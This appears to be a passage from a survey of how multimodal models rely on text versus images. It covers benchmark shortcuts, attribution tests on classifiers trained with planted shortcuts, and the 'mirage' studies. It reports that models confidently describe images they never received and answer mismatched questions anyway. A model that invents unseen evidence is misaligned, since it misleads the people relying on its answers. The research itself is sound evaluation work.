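LSMI's macro F1 is below that of random guessing, even though its estimates were nearly perfect on the logic data that Yang and colleagues used. In that data, the generating rules determine the types of information. Real questions are much harder to estimate from, and the low F1 suggests that LSMI gave most questions the same one or two labels. Even the best method got almost four in ten questions wrong.

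Some of those errors may be in the human labels. Annotators' chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.76 with the complete input, 0.56 with only the image and 0.63 with only the question. Guessing also adds noise. If five people guess between two options, there is a 50% chance that at least three are right, so a question that needs both modalities can easily appear to need only one. With four options, the chance is about 10%.

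Hiding the question also makes the image condition stricter than it sounds. One ScienceQA item shows a diagram of a food web and asks whether black rockfish or sea otters contain matter that was once part of phytoplankton. Someone with only the diagram and the two names doesn't know what to look for, so the item counts as textual-dominant. By contrast, a SEED-Bench item asks which object has a green blanket on its back, and people can pick "horse" without reading the question because horses fill the picture. They can also pick it without the picture, because the other options, a bicycle, a car and a building, don't have backs to put blankets on.

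Human and automatic labels can also be compared by their totals for a whole dataset, which is a weaker test. In *Text Takes Over*, annotators considered about 80% of the samples in two intent-detection datasets text-biased. With automatic labels, based on the smallest set of modalities that a model needed, the figures were 70% and 58%. Both methods labelled most samples text-biased, but the totals don't show whether they chose the same ones.

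### The modality importance score

*Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar measure, the modality importance score, for questions about subtitled videos. GPT-4 Turbo answered each question from the video frames, the subtitles, or both. With two modalities, this score is the same as the removal score computed earlier for the six cases, with the video in place of the image and the subtitles in place of the text.

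The labels make finer distinctions than a comparison of two scores. A question is "modality-agnostic correct" when every answer is right, "modality-agnostic incorrect" when every answer is wrong, and "complementary" when only the joint input gives the right answer. Cases C, F and D therefore get separate labels, although case E still counts as biased towards the image.

Four people in two groups answered 197 questions from TVQA, a dataset about television shows. Each group saw one modality first and then both, and everyone rated their confidence. Answers were weighted by confidence, so two right answers given with little confidence were not enough to make a modality sufficient. The automatic labels mostly matched the human ones on questions where the participants in each condition were all right or all wrong. There were 77 such questions, according to the poster by Park and colleagues, and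 they are probably the easiest to label.

Across all the questions, Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was about 0.3. The paper calls this "moderate", but the poster calls it "fair", which is the usual term for that value. Kappa calculated from the counts implied by Lin and colleagues' results is higher for their vote, at about 0.46 on Fakeddit and 0.57 on MMFakeBench, though with fewer categories and different data.

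The score disagreed with people partly because it treated what the model failed to see as missing from the video. GPT-4 Turbo got eleven of the unanimous questions wrong under every condition, but people could answer eight of them from the video alone. The score also labelled only 2.1% of 1,019 TVQA questions complementary, and people found none among the unanimous ones. Complementary labels can also be mistakes. Park and colleagues looked at one from each of two other datasets. The first came from video frames that did not match the subtitles, and the second from a random choice between two correct options.

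The labels also depend on the model used. Of the TVQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo labelled subtitle-biased, Claude gave the same label to 75% and GPT-4o to 51%. The models almost never assigned opposite biases. Most disagreements were over questions that one model could answer from either modality and another from only one.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict how other models behave. They tested four video models after replacing either the subtitles or the video with those of another clip. On subtitle-biased questions, replacing the subtitles lowered average accuracy by 51.7 points, and replacing the video lowered it by 1.7. On video-biased questions, the drops were 1.0 points for subtitles and 19.0 for video. This is better evidence than the masking test with HAMMER, because none of these four models had produced the labels. It also shows that a label can predict model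 behaviour reasonably well on average even when it agrees only fairly well with people on individual questions.

### Classifiers with a planted bias

The most direct test of a reliance measure uses a classifier whose reliance is already known. Hessel and Lee tested interactions this way, using synthetic data that a classifier could label correctly only by combining two inputs. Hasić and colleagues tested single modalities by pairing a coloured picture of a digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. They trained one classifier to predict the digit in the picture and another to predict the number in the text. Both used the VLM Gemma-3-4B with a small network on top, and their test accuracies were 95.4% and 100% respectively. Neither classifier could gain accuracy by using the other modality, because it carried no information about the label.

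Each measure was applied to 100 inputs per classifier, and this was repeated with three random seeds. A hit means the measure gave the largest share to the modality the classifier had learnt to use.

| Method | Hits, image classifier (%) | Hits, text classifier (%) | Average text share, image classifier (%) | Average text share, text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 100 | 100 | 4.9 | 88.5 |
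| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 91.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 | 36.9 | 48.4 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Input × gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 22.7 |

The two best methods treat each modality as a single player. The others add up scores for small parts of the input. These scores are Shapley values estimated by masking or, in the last row, input values multiplied by their gradients (input × gradient). A method that labelled every sample "image" would get 100% on the first classifier and 0% on the second, and input × gradient comes close to those scores.

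The average shares show that these three methods did detect a difference between the classifiers. MM-SHAP, for example, gave text an average share of 55.0% for the classifier that ignored text and 64.6% for the classifier that used only text. But a 50% cut-off still put most of the inputs to both classifiers on the text side. The threshold in modality flow has the same problem. Ranking inputs by their share, or comparing one classifier with another, may therefore work where labels based on a fixed threshold fail.

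Identifying the dominant modality is also easier than measuring its share. If the image classifier ignored the text, the correct share for the image would be 100%. Counterfactual modality attribution gave the image 87.7%, and InterSHAP gave it 91.2%. Real classifiers usually depend on both modalities to some degree, and the experiment has no classifier that relies, say, 70% on text. Hasić and colleagues trained a third classifier to predict both numbers at once, but a hit rate for the dominant modality would not be meaningful for it.

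In their second experiment, Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in only a few training samples. A small marker in the corner of the picture indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs, and in a separate setting a line of text revealed the label in 2%. In OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, a hospital's mark on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6% of studies. They then tested inputs where the shortcut contradicted the other evidence and kept those where the classifier followed the shortcut, because the cause of those predictions is known almost as well as it can be.

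On OpenI, the average attribution to the image was 18.8% without the mark and 77.7% with it. To find such shortcut cases automatically, Hasić and colleagues looked for predictions with unusual attribution patterns. The AUROC, here the chance that a random shortcut case looks more unusual than a random ordinary one, was 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on OpenI. InterSHAP did about as well, at 0.985 and 1.000, while MM-SHAP did worse than chance, at 0.438 and 0.360. When set to flag predictions at least as unusual as the top 10% of a reference set, their method caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

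The groups were small, however, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for OpenI. Zero false alarms among 10 ordinary inputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The shortcuts were also rare by design, which favours a method that looks for unusual predictions.

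## How one modality alone can earn a high multimodal score

Except when researchers plant them to test reliance measures, shortcuts usually get into benchmarks by accident, as people write questions, choose pictures and draft answer options. A model that finds these shortcuts can score well from the text or the image alone.

### Paired images and benign confounders

Madaan and colleagues recount that models reached high accuracy on VQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about pictures, by guessing the usual answer to each type of question. VQA v2, released in 2017, paired every question with two pictures that have different answers, so a model that sees only the question can be right on at most one of them. VQA-CP then made answer frequencies differ between training and test data, and later test sets targeted shortcuts that combine picture and question. More recently, MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam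 questions, filtered out the MMMU questions that text-only models could solve.

Kiela and colleagues applied the pairing idea to memes. For each hateful meme, their annotators looked for a replacement picture and a replacement caption that would make it harmless. Building the 10,000-meme dataset took annotators an average of 27 minutes per meme. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of picture and caption, 10% are hateful through one modality alone, 20% are harmless because of a new picture, 20% because of a new caption, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

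This design limits how well a model can score using one modality, but the limit is well above chance. Suppose every confounder is in the test set together with its hateful original. Out of 100 memes, 20 harmless ones then share their captions with 20 hateful ones. A text-only model can get at most half of those 40 right, but the design allows it to get the other 60 right, so its ceiling is 80%. The ceiling for an image-only model is also 80%.

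On this hateful-meme benchmark, text alone reached 62.8% accuracy, and two image-only models reached 52.4% and 52.7% (guessing gives 50%). A text model that recognised every unimodally hateful meme and guessed on the rest would score 55%, so the captions probably contain some further cues. Simple fusion didn't clearly improve on text alone. Averaging the scores of a text model and an image model gave 63.2%, and a small network on their joined features gave 61.5%. The best multimodal model, a Visual BERT pretrained on captioned photographs, reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. A multimodal score in the low sixties on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model uses the pictures.

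### Four conditions on 23 benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues used permutation to compare 23 benchmarks of questions about images. They ran each one under four conditions:

1. The right image with the right question.
2. The right image with a question from another sample, which measures what the image contributes alone.
3. The right question with an image from another sample, which measures what the text contributes alone.
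4. An image and a question that both come from other samples, which gives a chance level.

The experiment used the majority vote of three versions of Cambrian-1, an open vision-language model, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the vote, in per cent, on six of the benchmarks. AI2D contains questions about school science diagrams, MMBench contains multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities, and POPE contains yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

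| Benchmark | Both right | Text only | Image only | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 65 | 32 | 7 | 6 |
| AI2D | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| ScienceQA | 39 | 37 | 24 | 19 |
| MMBench (English) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 |
| ChartQA | 75 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |

Scores from text alone were 26 points above chance on GQA and 35 points above chance on AI2D. On ScienceQA, adding the correct image raised the text-only score by only two points. On MMBench, scores from the image alone were 41 points above chance. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have often introduced image shortcuts instead.

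The image-only test seems to replace the question but keep the answer options. In one example, a picture of two creatures comes with a question about where the giraffe is and the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model answers "symbiotic", which is the right answer to the original question. The options show that the original question was about a relationship, so the model has the image and a good part of the text. An image-only score of 72% on MMBench therefore means that the question sentence is often unnecessary, not that the model ignores text.

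Only four of the 23 benchmarks count as requiring both modalities: POPE and MME (both sets of yes-or-no questions), a set of questions about COCO photographs, and V\*, which tests whether models can find details in high-resolution pictures. POPE and MME contain questions with opposite answers about the same pictures, so a model that relies on one modality gets one of the questions wrong.

The four are not sharply separated from the rest. Text alone achieves about 15% of the possible gain over chance on POPE (6 of 40 points) and about the same on ChartQA (11 of 75), which Madaan and colleagues list as dependent on text. An overall score can also hide opposite patterns. On the COCO questions, text alone scored 54% on relative location, where chance was 32%, and 4% on counting, where chance was 22%. These deviations nearly cancel, so text appears to give no advantage on the benchmark as a whole.

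Larger models did not depend less on one modality. Between the 8- and 34-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 42% to 49% on MMMU and from 73% to 80% on AI2D. Text-only accuracy rose just as much, from 35% to 42% on MMMU and from 56% to 64% on AI2D, so the models improved equally without the right image. POPE scores hardly changed with size. But the three versions are built on different language models, so they differ in more than size.

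Madaan and colleagues also compared Cambrian-1 8B with three other models of similar size, the newest being Qwen3-VL 8B from late 2025, to see whether better scores reflect better multimodal learning or better use of single modalities. Their results suggest that the answer depends on the benchmark. On the Chinese version of MMBench, accuracy rose from 76% for Cambrian-1 to 88% for Qwen3-VL, and image-only accuracy rose from 68% to 75%. On MMStar, a benchmark of human-checked questions about images, accuracy rose from 46% to 64%, but text-only accuracy rose only from 21% to 23% and image-only accuracy from 34% to 35%. Nearly all of that gain must come from using the image and the question together.

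In a small extra test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received mismatched pictures and questions, with "none" among the options. One question was about the air temperature on a cold, rainy day, with the options "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". Both models detected the mismatch but still answered from the picture, choosing "sour" with stated confidences of 1.0 and 0.95.

### Answering without the image

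In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without sending any image, which removes the visual input that a swapped image would still provide. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. For example, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray and Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, without receiving either image. On 200 such questions, the tested models did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

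The mirage rate measures how often a model invents an image. A second measure, the mirage score, concerns accuracy:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Asadi and colleagues measured how much of their accuracy GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) kept without images on six benchmarks, two of which use video. The models kept 70–80% on average, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The prompts were the same with and without images. Each included the dataset's name and an instruction to answer from the image, and the multiple-choice prompts also required exactly one answer. A model that followed these instructions could not decline to answer. In a separate test, naming the dataset raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical benchmarks.

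Random guessing also raises the mirage score. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 75% right with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, although it has learnt nothing from the text. Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies before computing the score would bring it to 0.

Asadi and colleagues' counts don't quite support their claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 questions right (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points. Its mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images, was 47%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, its mirage score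 was 49%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had mirage scores of 67–75% on these two benchmarks, much closer to the reported average.

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions without the images. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the large multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

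This shows that text alone can earn a top score on ReXVQA, but not that the large models earned theirs that way, since nobody had fine-tuned them on the benchmark. The radiologists had no chance to learn its patterns either. Asadi and colleagues chose a base model released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to include the test questions.

An ordinary text-only run would have missed much of this shortcut, because the model had to learn it from the benchmark's own questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes that designers check for such shortcuts by splitting the test set into several parts. They train a model on the non-visual input of all but one part, then have it answer the questions in the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every question a bias score.

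A model's score without images also depends on how the prompt is worded. Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2, a split that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

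They suggest that the model works in two modes, and that when it assumes an image is there, it can exploit patterns it doesn't use when guessing openly. They acknowledge that this is an inference. The added instruction also asked the model to draw on its knowledge and give reasons, which could have changed its answers in other ways. Whatever the explanation, a check that tells the model to guess finds fewer of the questions it can answer without the image.

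### Newer models

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the missing-image test on 28 models, some released in the second half of 2026. The benchmark has 1,116 questions about experimental data in chemistry, biology and materials science. Its makers had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text. Together, the models gave 11,102 correct answers with images and 6,570 without, so their accuracy without images was 59% of their accuracy with them.

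The models differed greatly in how often their responses mentioned the missing image. In the table, "withheld" is the share of questions on which a model's response mentioned the missing image and gave no answer. Those responses count as wrong. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the accuracy on the remaining questions.

| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Withheld (%) | Right among the rest (%) |
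|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 19.9 | 48.0 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 19.2 | 48.5 | 37 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0 | 12.8 | 51.2 | 26 |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3 | 15.6 | 0.5 | 16 |

Much of the gap between the mirage scores of GPT-6 Astra (37%) and Gemini 4 Argon (57%) comes from GPT-6 Astra declining to answer, so the gap may overstate how much more it depends on the images. When GPT-6 Astra did answer, it was right slightly more often than Gemini 4 Argon, though it may have answered mainly the questions that the text made easier. A low score without images can therefore mean that the text reveals little about the answer or that the model declines to answer when it lacks enough information.

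Intern-S1 Pro, a model specialised in science, scored less than a point lower without the images. Its mirage score is 96%, mostly because it gained so little from them. The Claude models' results are harder to interpret because Han and colleagues counted safety refusals as wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 questions with images.

Two other 2026 studies measured how often models answer without valid evidence, whether or not the answer is right. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates between 57% and 75% for 14 vision-language models on about 19,000 samples. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten models answered 45–88% of questions when the image was blank or wrong, and training reduced this to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered when the image was blank, but they still answered some questions when it was a wrong image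 of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. They also declined some questions whose images were valid.

### Filtering out the compromised questions

If a benchmark contains questions that text alone can answer, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
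3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever else it can answer.
4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it to three benchmarks, skipping the optional step, and it removed 74–77% of the questions. The table shows the number of questions and each model's percentage accuracy with images, before and after cleaning.

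| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks. After cleaning, second and third place were about 10 questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and about 5 on MMMU-Pro, so the new order could easily be chance. The clearer change is that GPT-5.1 lost its 8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

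Most of the questions that B-Clean removes may be sound. Suppose that every question in a benchmark needs the image and has five options, and that three models without the image guess at random. Each guess is wrong with probability 4/5, so all three are wrong with probability (4/5)³ = 0.512. B-Clean would keep only the questions that all three got wrong, about 51%, and remove the other 49%, even though they also need the image. With ten models it would remove about 89%. The share removed therefore depends on the number of models and options as well as on the questions themselves.

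The three models did better than random guessing, but they often got different questions right. On MicroVQA, they got 44%, 45% and 32% right without images. Cleaning removed 77% of the questions, close to the 79% expected if the three sets of right answers were unrelated. If the answers to a fixed set of questions could be inferred from the text, the three sets would largely coincide, and cleaning would remove little more than 45%. Many of the removed questions were probably lucky guesses by a single model. The right answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where cleaning removed 74% and 75% of the questions, compared with the 82% and 85% expected from unrelated sets.

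Cleaning also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so if the model can't interpret a microscope picture and falls back on the answer the text suggests, it will be wrong again. A model not used in the filtering would have an unfair advantage, because the filter has not removed the questions that model can guess from the text. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing such a model with the others or treating the cleaned scores as absolute.

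Repeated runs, as in *MMGist*, would remove most of the luck. If a model had to answer a question correctly in each of three runs, with the options reshuffled each time, three random guessers would remove about 2.4% of the questions, compared with 49% under the present rule.

### Debiased intent data

*Text Takes Over* applied a stricter filter to MIntRec and MIntRec2.0, two datasets of video clips for identifying a speaker's intent, such as thanking or joking. It split each dataset into five parts and trained three text classifiers on three of them, using the fourth to decide when to stop training and the fifth for testing. It rotated the parts until every clip had been tested once. The classifiers were BERT, Llama-2-7B and SDIF, a small multimodal network with its sound and video masked. A clip counted as text-biased if at least two of the three classified it correctly.

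The filter removed about 70% of MIntRec and more than 50% of MIntRec2.0. Luck plays almost no role here, because MIntRec has 20 intents and three random guessers would remove only 0.7% of its clips. Six MIntRec intents, including "thank", "apologise" and "greet", had so few clips left that the researchers dropped them.

Accuracy fell sharply on what remained. To check whether the smaller training set was responsible, the researchers also trained and tested on random subsets of the same size. These are the accuracies on MIntRec:

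| Model | Input | Random subset (%) | Filtered set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Text | 67.6 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Text | 72.2 | 32.4 |
| SDIF | Text, sound, video | 59.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 73.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | Text, video frames | 63.0 | 52.9 |

The smaller amount of data explains little of the fall. SDIF, which also had sound and video, did almost as badly as BERT, so its earlier score must have come mostly from the words. But part of the fall comes from how the clips were selected, as it did with B-Clean. BERT and SDIF helped to choose the clips, and they have the lowest scores in the table. GPT-4o, which took no part in the filtering, still got 44.9% right from the text alone, with 14 intents to choose from. The filter had removed the clips that three weaker models could classify from text, but many of the remaining clips still had text cues that a stronger model could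 use.

Filtering did reveal a benefit from the video on MIntRec2.0. GPT-4o scored 50.7% with or without frames on the random subset, but on the filtered set it scored 30.5% with frames and 26.0% without, a difference of about 40 of the 891 clips. The corresponding MIntRec test set has only 108 clips, so its scores are much less precise. GPT-4o's text-only score was 60.4% on the original MIntRec test set and 73.1% on the random subset.

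### Is redundancy harmless?

A good text-only score is arguably no cause for concern, because images and text naturally share information. A recipe and a photograph of the finished dish both show what the dish is, so a classifier that uses only the recipe is right for a good reason.

For intent detection, the argument mostly holds. "Thank you" is real evidence that someone is thanking, and people will go on using the phrase. The filtered version of MIntRec contains no clips of thanking, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to how well a system would work in ordinary conversation. It measures how well a model does when the words alone don't make the intent clear. Anyone choosing a system for practical use would want the original score as well.

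The argument fails for a question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", which Asadi and colleagues sent without an image. The question contains no information about the patient, so it can't be redundant with the X-ray. A model that answers correctly without the X-ray has used how common each fracture is, how the options were written, or a memory of the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues add that a well-grounded model should ask for the missing image, and that the benchmarks are meant to measure visual understanding.

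Real redundancy can also be useful because a classifier that has learnt from both modalities can still answer when one is blurred or missing. But a model that has learnt only the text gets the same benchmark score on redundant samples. The image-only condition, which swaps the text, separates the two models because only the one that has learnt from both modalities still does well. Madaan and colleagues recommend publishing text-only, image-only and random baselines next to every overall score.

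## What happens when data shift or text and image disagree

Suppose a meme classifier chooses between two equally common labels and can use two cues, a word in the caption and an object in the picture. In the training data, the word agrees with the label 90% of the time and the object 80%. In the test data, the word agrees only 10% of the time, while the object's rate stays at 80%. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution test because the test data differ from the training data in a known way.

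| Model | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the text cue | 90% | 10% |
| Follows the image cue | 80% | 80% |

The text-reliant model scores 10 points higher than the image-reliant model on an ordinary held-out test, but 70 points lower after the shift. If a model follows the text cue on a random share of samples and the image cue on the rest, every extra 10% of samples decided by text raises its score by 1 point on the ordinary test and lowers it by 7 points after the shift.

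Both models in the table rely entirely on one modality, so an accurate reliance score would be equally extreme for both. Only the text-reliant model fails, because only its cue changed. That model is the better one as long as the word's agreement is above 80%, so it would have stayed ahead if the agreement had remained at 90%.

A model that uses both cues can fail in the same way. If the cues make their errors independently, the best weights on the training data are the log-odds that each cue is right, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for the text and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 for the image. The model then follows the text whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same labels as the text-reliant model and its accuracy also falls to 10%, although the image has almost two fifths of the total weight. When the cues agree, the model gives its label a probability of 97%, but after the shift only 31% of those labels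 are right.

### VQA-CP

The best-known test of this kind is VQA-CP, which Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by their first few words and their answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. If "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is in the training set, then "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white" is there too, while the questions about black dogs may all be in the test set. They did not change the distribution of the images.

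Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately on the ordinary and the rearranged version:

| Model | Ordinary VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Network that receives only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| The same network with the image added | 51.6 | 19.7 |
| SAN, which attends to parts of the image | 52.0 | 25.0 |
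| NMN, which assembles a network to suit each question | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 |

The first row would be zero if the annotators had always agreed on the answers. Adding the image to the question-only network raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the ordinary test but by only 3.7 under the shift, so the network had learnt little from the images that it could use once the usual answers changed. MCB's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, worse than random guessing, as one would expect when a cue reverses.

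VQA-CP is a harsh test, though, and bias does not cause all of the drop. A model that never saw "black" as the answer to a "what color is the" question during training has to transfer the word from other kinds of question, and some models that use the image may fail to do this.

### A loss that allows for the shortcut

Guo and colleagues built shifted versions of two more datasets. In one, each digit has different colours in training and in testing. In the other, made from the Kinetics videos, the most common action for a given object changes. For example, apples usually appear with picking fruit in training but with other actions in the test. The models' wrong answers roughly followed the frequencies in the training data. For instance, the models often misclassified blue digits as 0, the most common blue digit in training.

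Their remedy, MMDB, is a change to the loss. It replaces each label's logit with the cosine of the angle between the fused features and the label's weights, subtracts a margin m(c), and multiplies the result by a scale s:

z(c) = s × (cos θ(c) − m(c))

m(c) = 1 − (share of label c among training samples with the same biased cue)

Suppose 70% of the "what color" questions in training have the answer "white" and 5% have "black". The margins are 0.3 and 0.95, so with s = 10, "white" starts 6.5 logits ahead. A white plate produces little error, while a black plate produces a large error until the features clearly indicate "black". Since the margins already account for how common each answer is, training puts less pressure on the network to learn it. The margins are not used at test time, so "white" no longer gets this advantage.

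The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Cosines only" is the same loss with every margin set to zero.

| Data | Model | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Shifted, cosines only | Shifted, MMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | LeNet | 99.4 | 57.4 | 55.9 | 69.6 |
| | ResNet18 | 99.0 | 40.2 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| Questions (VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2) | Counter | 64.7 | 37.7 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| | UpDn | 61.3 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 54.7 |
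| | LXMERT | 73.1 | 51.8 | 58.1 | 71.4 |
| Videos (Kinetics-400) | I3D-ResNet50 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

MMDB beat the ordinary loss on every model, but for Counter and the video network, using cosines without the margins produced most of the gain. The digit results also varied a lot between runs. LeNet's accuracy on shifted data had a standard deviation of 11 points over five runs, almost as large as its gain.

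LXMERT's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of VQA-CP v2 rose from 46.7% to 91.4%, above the 88.3% it reached on the ordinary dataset. A loss that only removed the shortcut should not make the shifted test easier than the ordinary one. The margins probably push the model towards answers that were rare in training, which raises accuracy on VQA-CP, as it did for the CSS method discussed earlier. The method also requires knowing in advance which modality is biased and which cue to count, such as colour or question type.

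The video network lost less than 4 points under the shift. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the most commonly detected object is a person, and people appear in a fairly even mix of actions. Building a shift into a dataset has little effect if the cue was already weak.

### Extra text about the same picture

Predictions can also fail when the input gains text that shouldn't affect the label. Verma, Vinay and colleagues (2022) tested this on two classifiers in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*. One sorted tweets sent during disasters into five categories, such as damage to infrastructure, and the other sorted Reddit posts into creepy, rage, gore and happy. Both joined the features of a text network and an image network.

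One method takes keywords from a post's text and the names of large objects in its picture, has a language model write a passage using them, and appends the passage to the original text. The added text mostly repeats what the picture already shows, so a classifier that judges text and picture together should be able to ignore it. However, adding it lowered classifier performance by 23.3% on disaster tweets and 22.5% on Reddit posts. Human raters found these passages more realistic than those from the best competing method.

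Verma and colleagues trained the language model to write passages that make the classifier fail, so the drops are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a longer caption. The drops also don't show that the classifiers relied too much on text, because text optimised against a classifier could mislead it even if it weighed both modalities sensibly.

### Irrelevant captions and images

*Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of irrelevant input that does not deliberately contradict the answer. Each of its four-option questions has its answer in the image or in the accompanying text, but never in both. For example, one painting shows a pink flag, and its caption describes the myth in the painting without mentioning the flag. One VLM wrote the questions, and a second answered each one from the image alone, the text alone and both together. A question about the image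 stayed in the dataset only if the second model answered it correctly from the image and from both, but incorrectly from the text. This filter removed 74.5% of the candidates. Human annotators confirmed for about 97% of a sample that only one of the two inputs contained the answer.

Zhou and colleagues define distraction as a model answering correctly from one modality, then incorrectly when the irrelevant modality is added. The table gives the distraction rate for seven open VLMs on questions about the image. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the rate expected if a model guessed at random whenever it couldn't tell the answer from the image, then guessed again when the caption was added.

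| Model | Right from the image alone (%) | Distracted by the caption (%) | Expected from fresh guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 13.6 | 29.3 |

The last column estimates the share of correct answers that would turn wrong if the model guessed again on the questions where it had guessed. For example, if a model answers 88 of 100 four-option questions correctly, its 12 wrong guesses imply about 4 lucky ones. If it guesses again, 3 of those 4 turn wrong, which is 3.4% of the 88 correct answers. The measured rates are close to these estimates for every model except the weakest, so much of the distraction on these questions could be unstable guessing. The caption's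 content does have some effect, because the rate always fell when Zhou and colleagues replaced the caption with unrelated or meaningless text of the same length.

Guessing can't explain the results on the harder set, MoGround-Human, for which a person wrote 125 captions that mention the wrong options without giving away the answer. The open models answered 75% of the questions correctly from the image alone, so guessing would produce a rate of about 8%, but the measured average was 27.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which answered 87% and 95% correctly from the image, had rates of 9.1% and 11.7%, also well above those expected from guessing.

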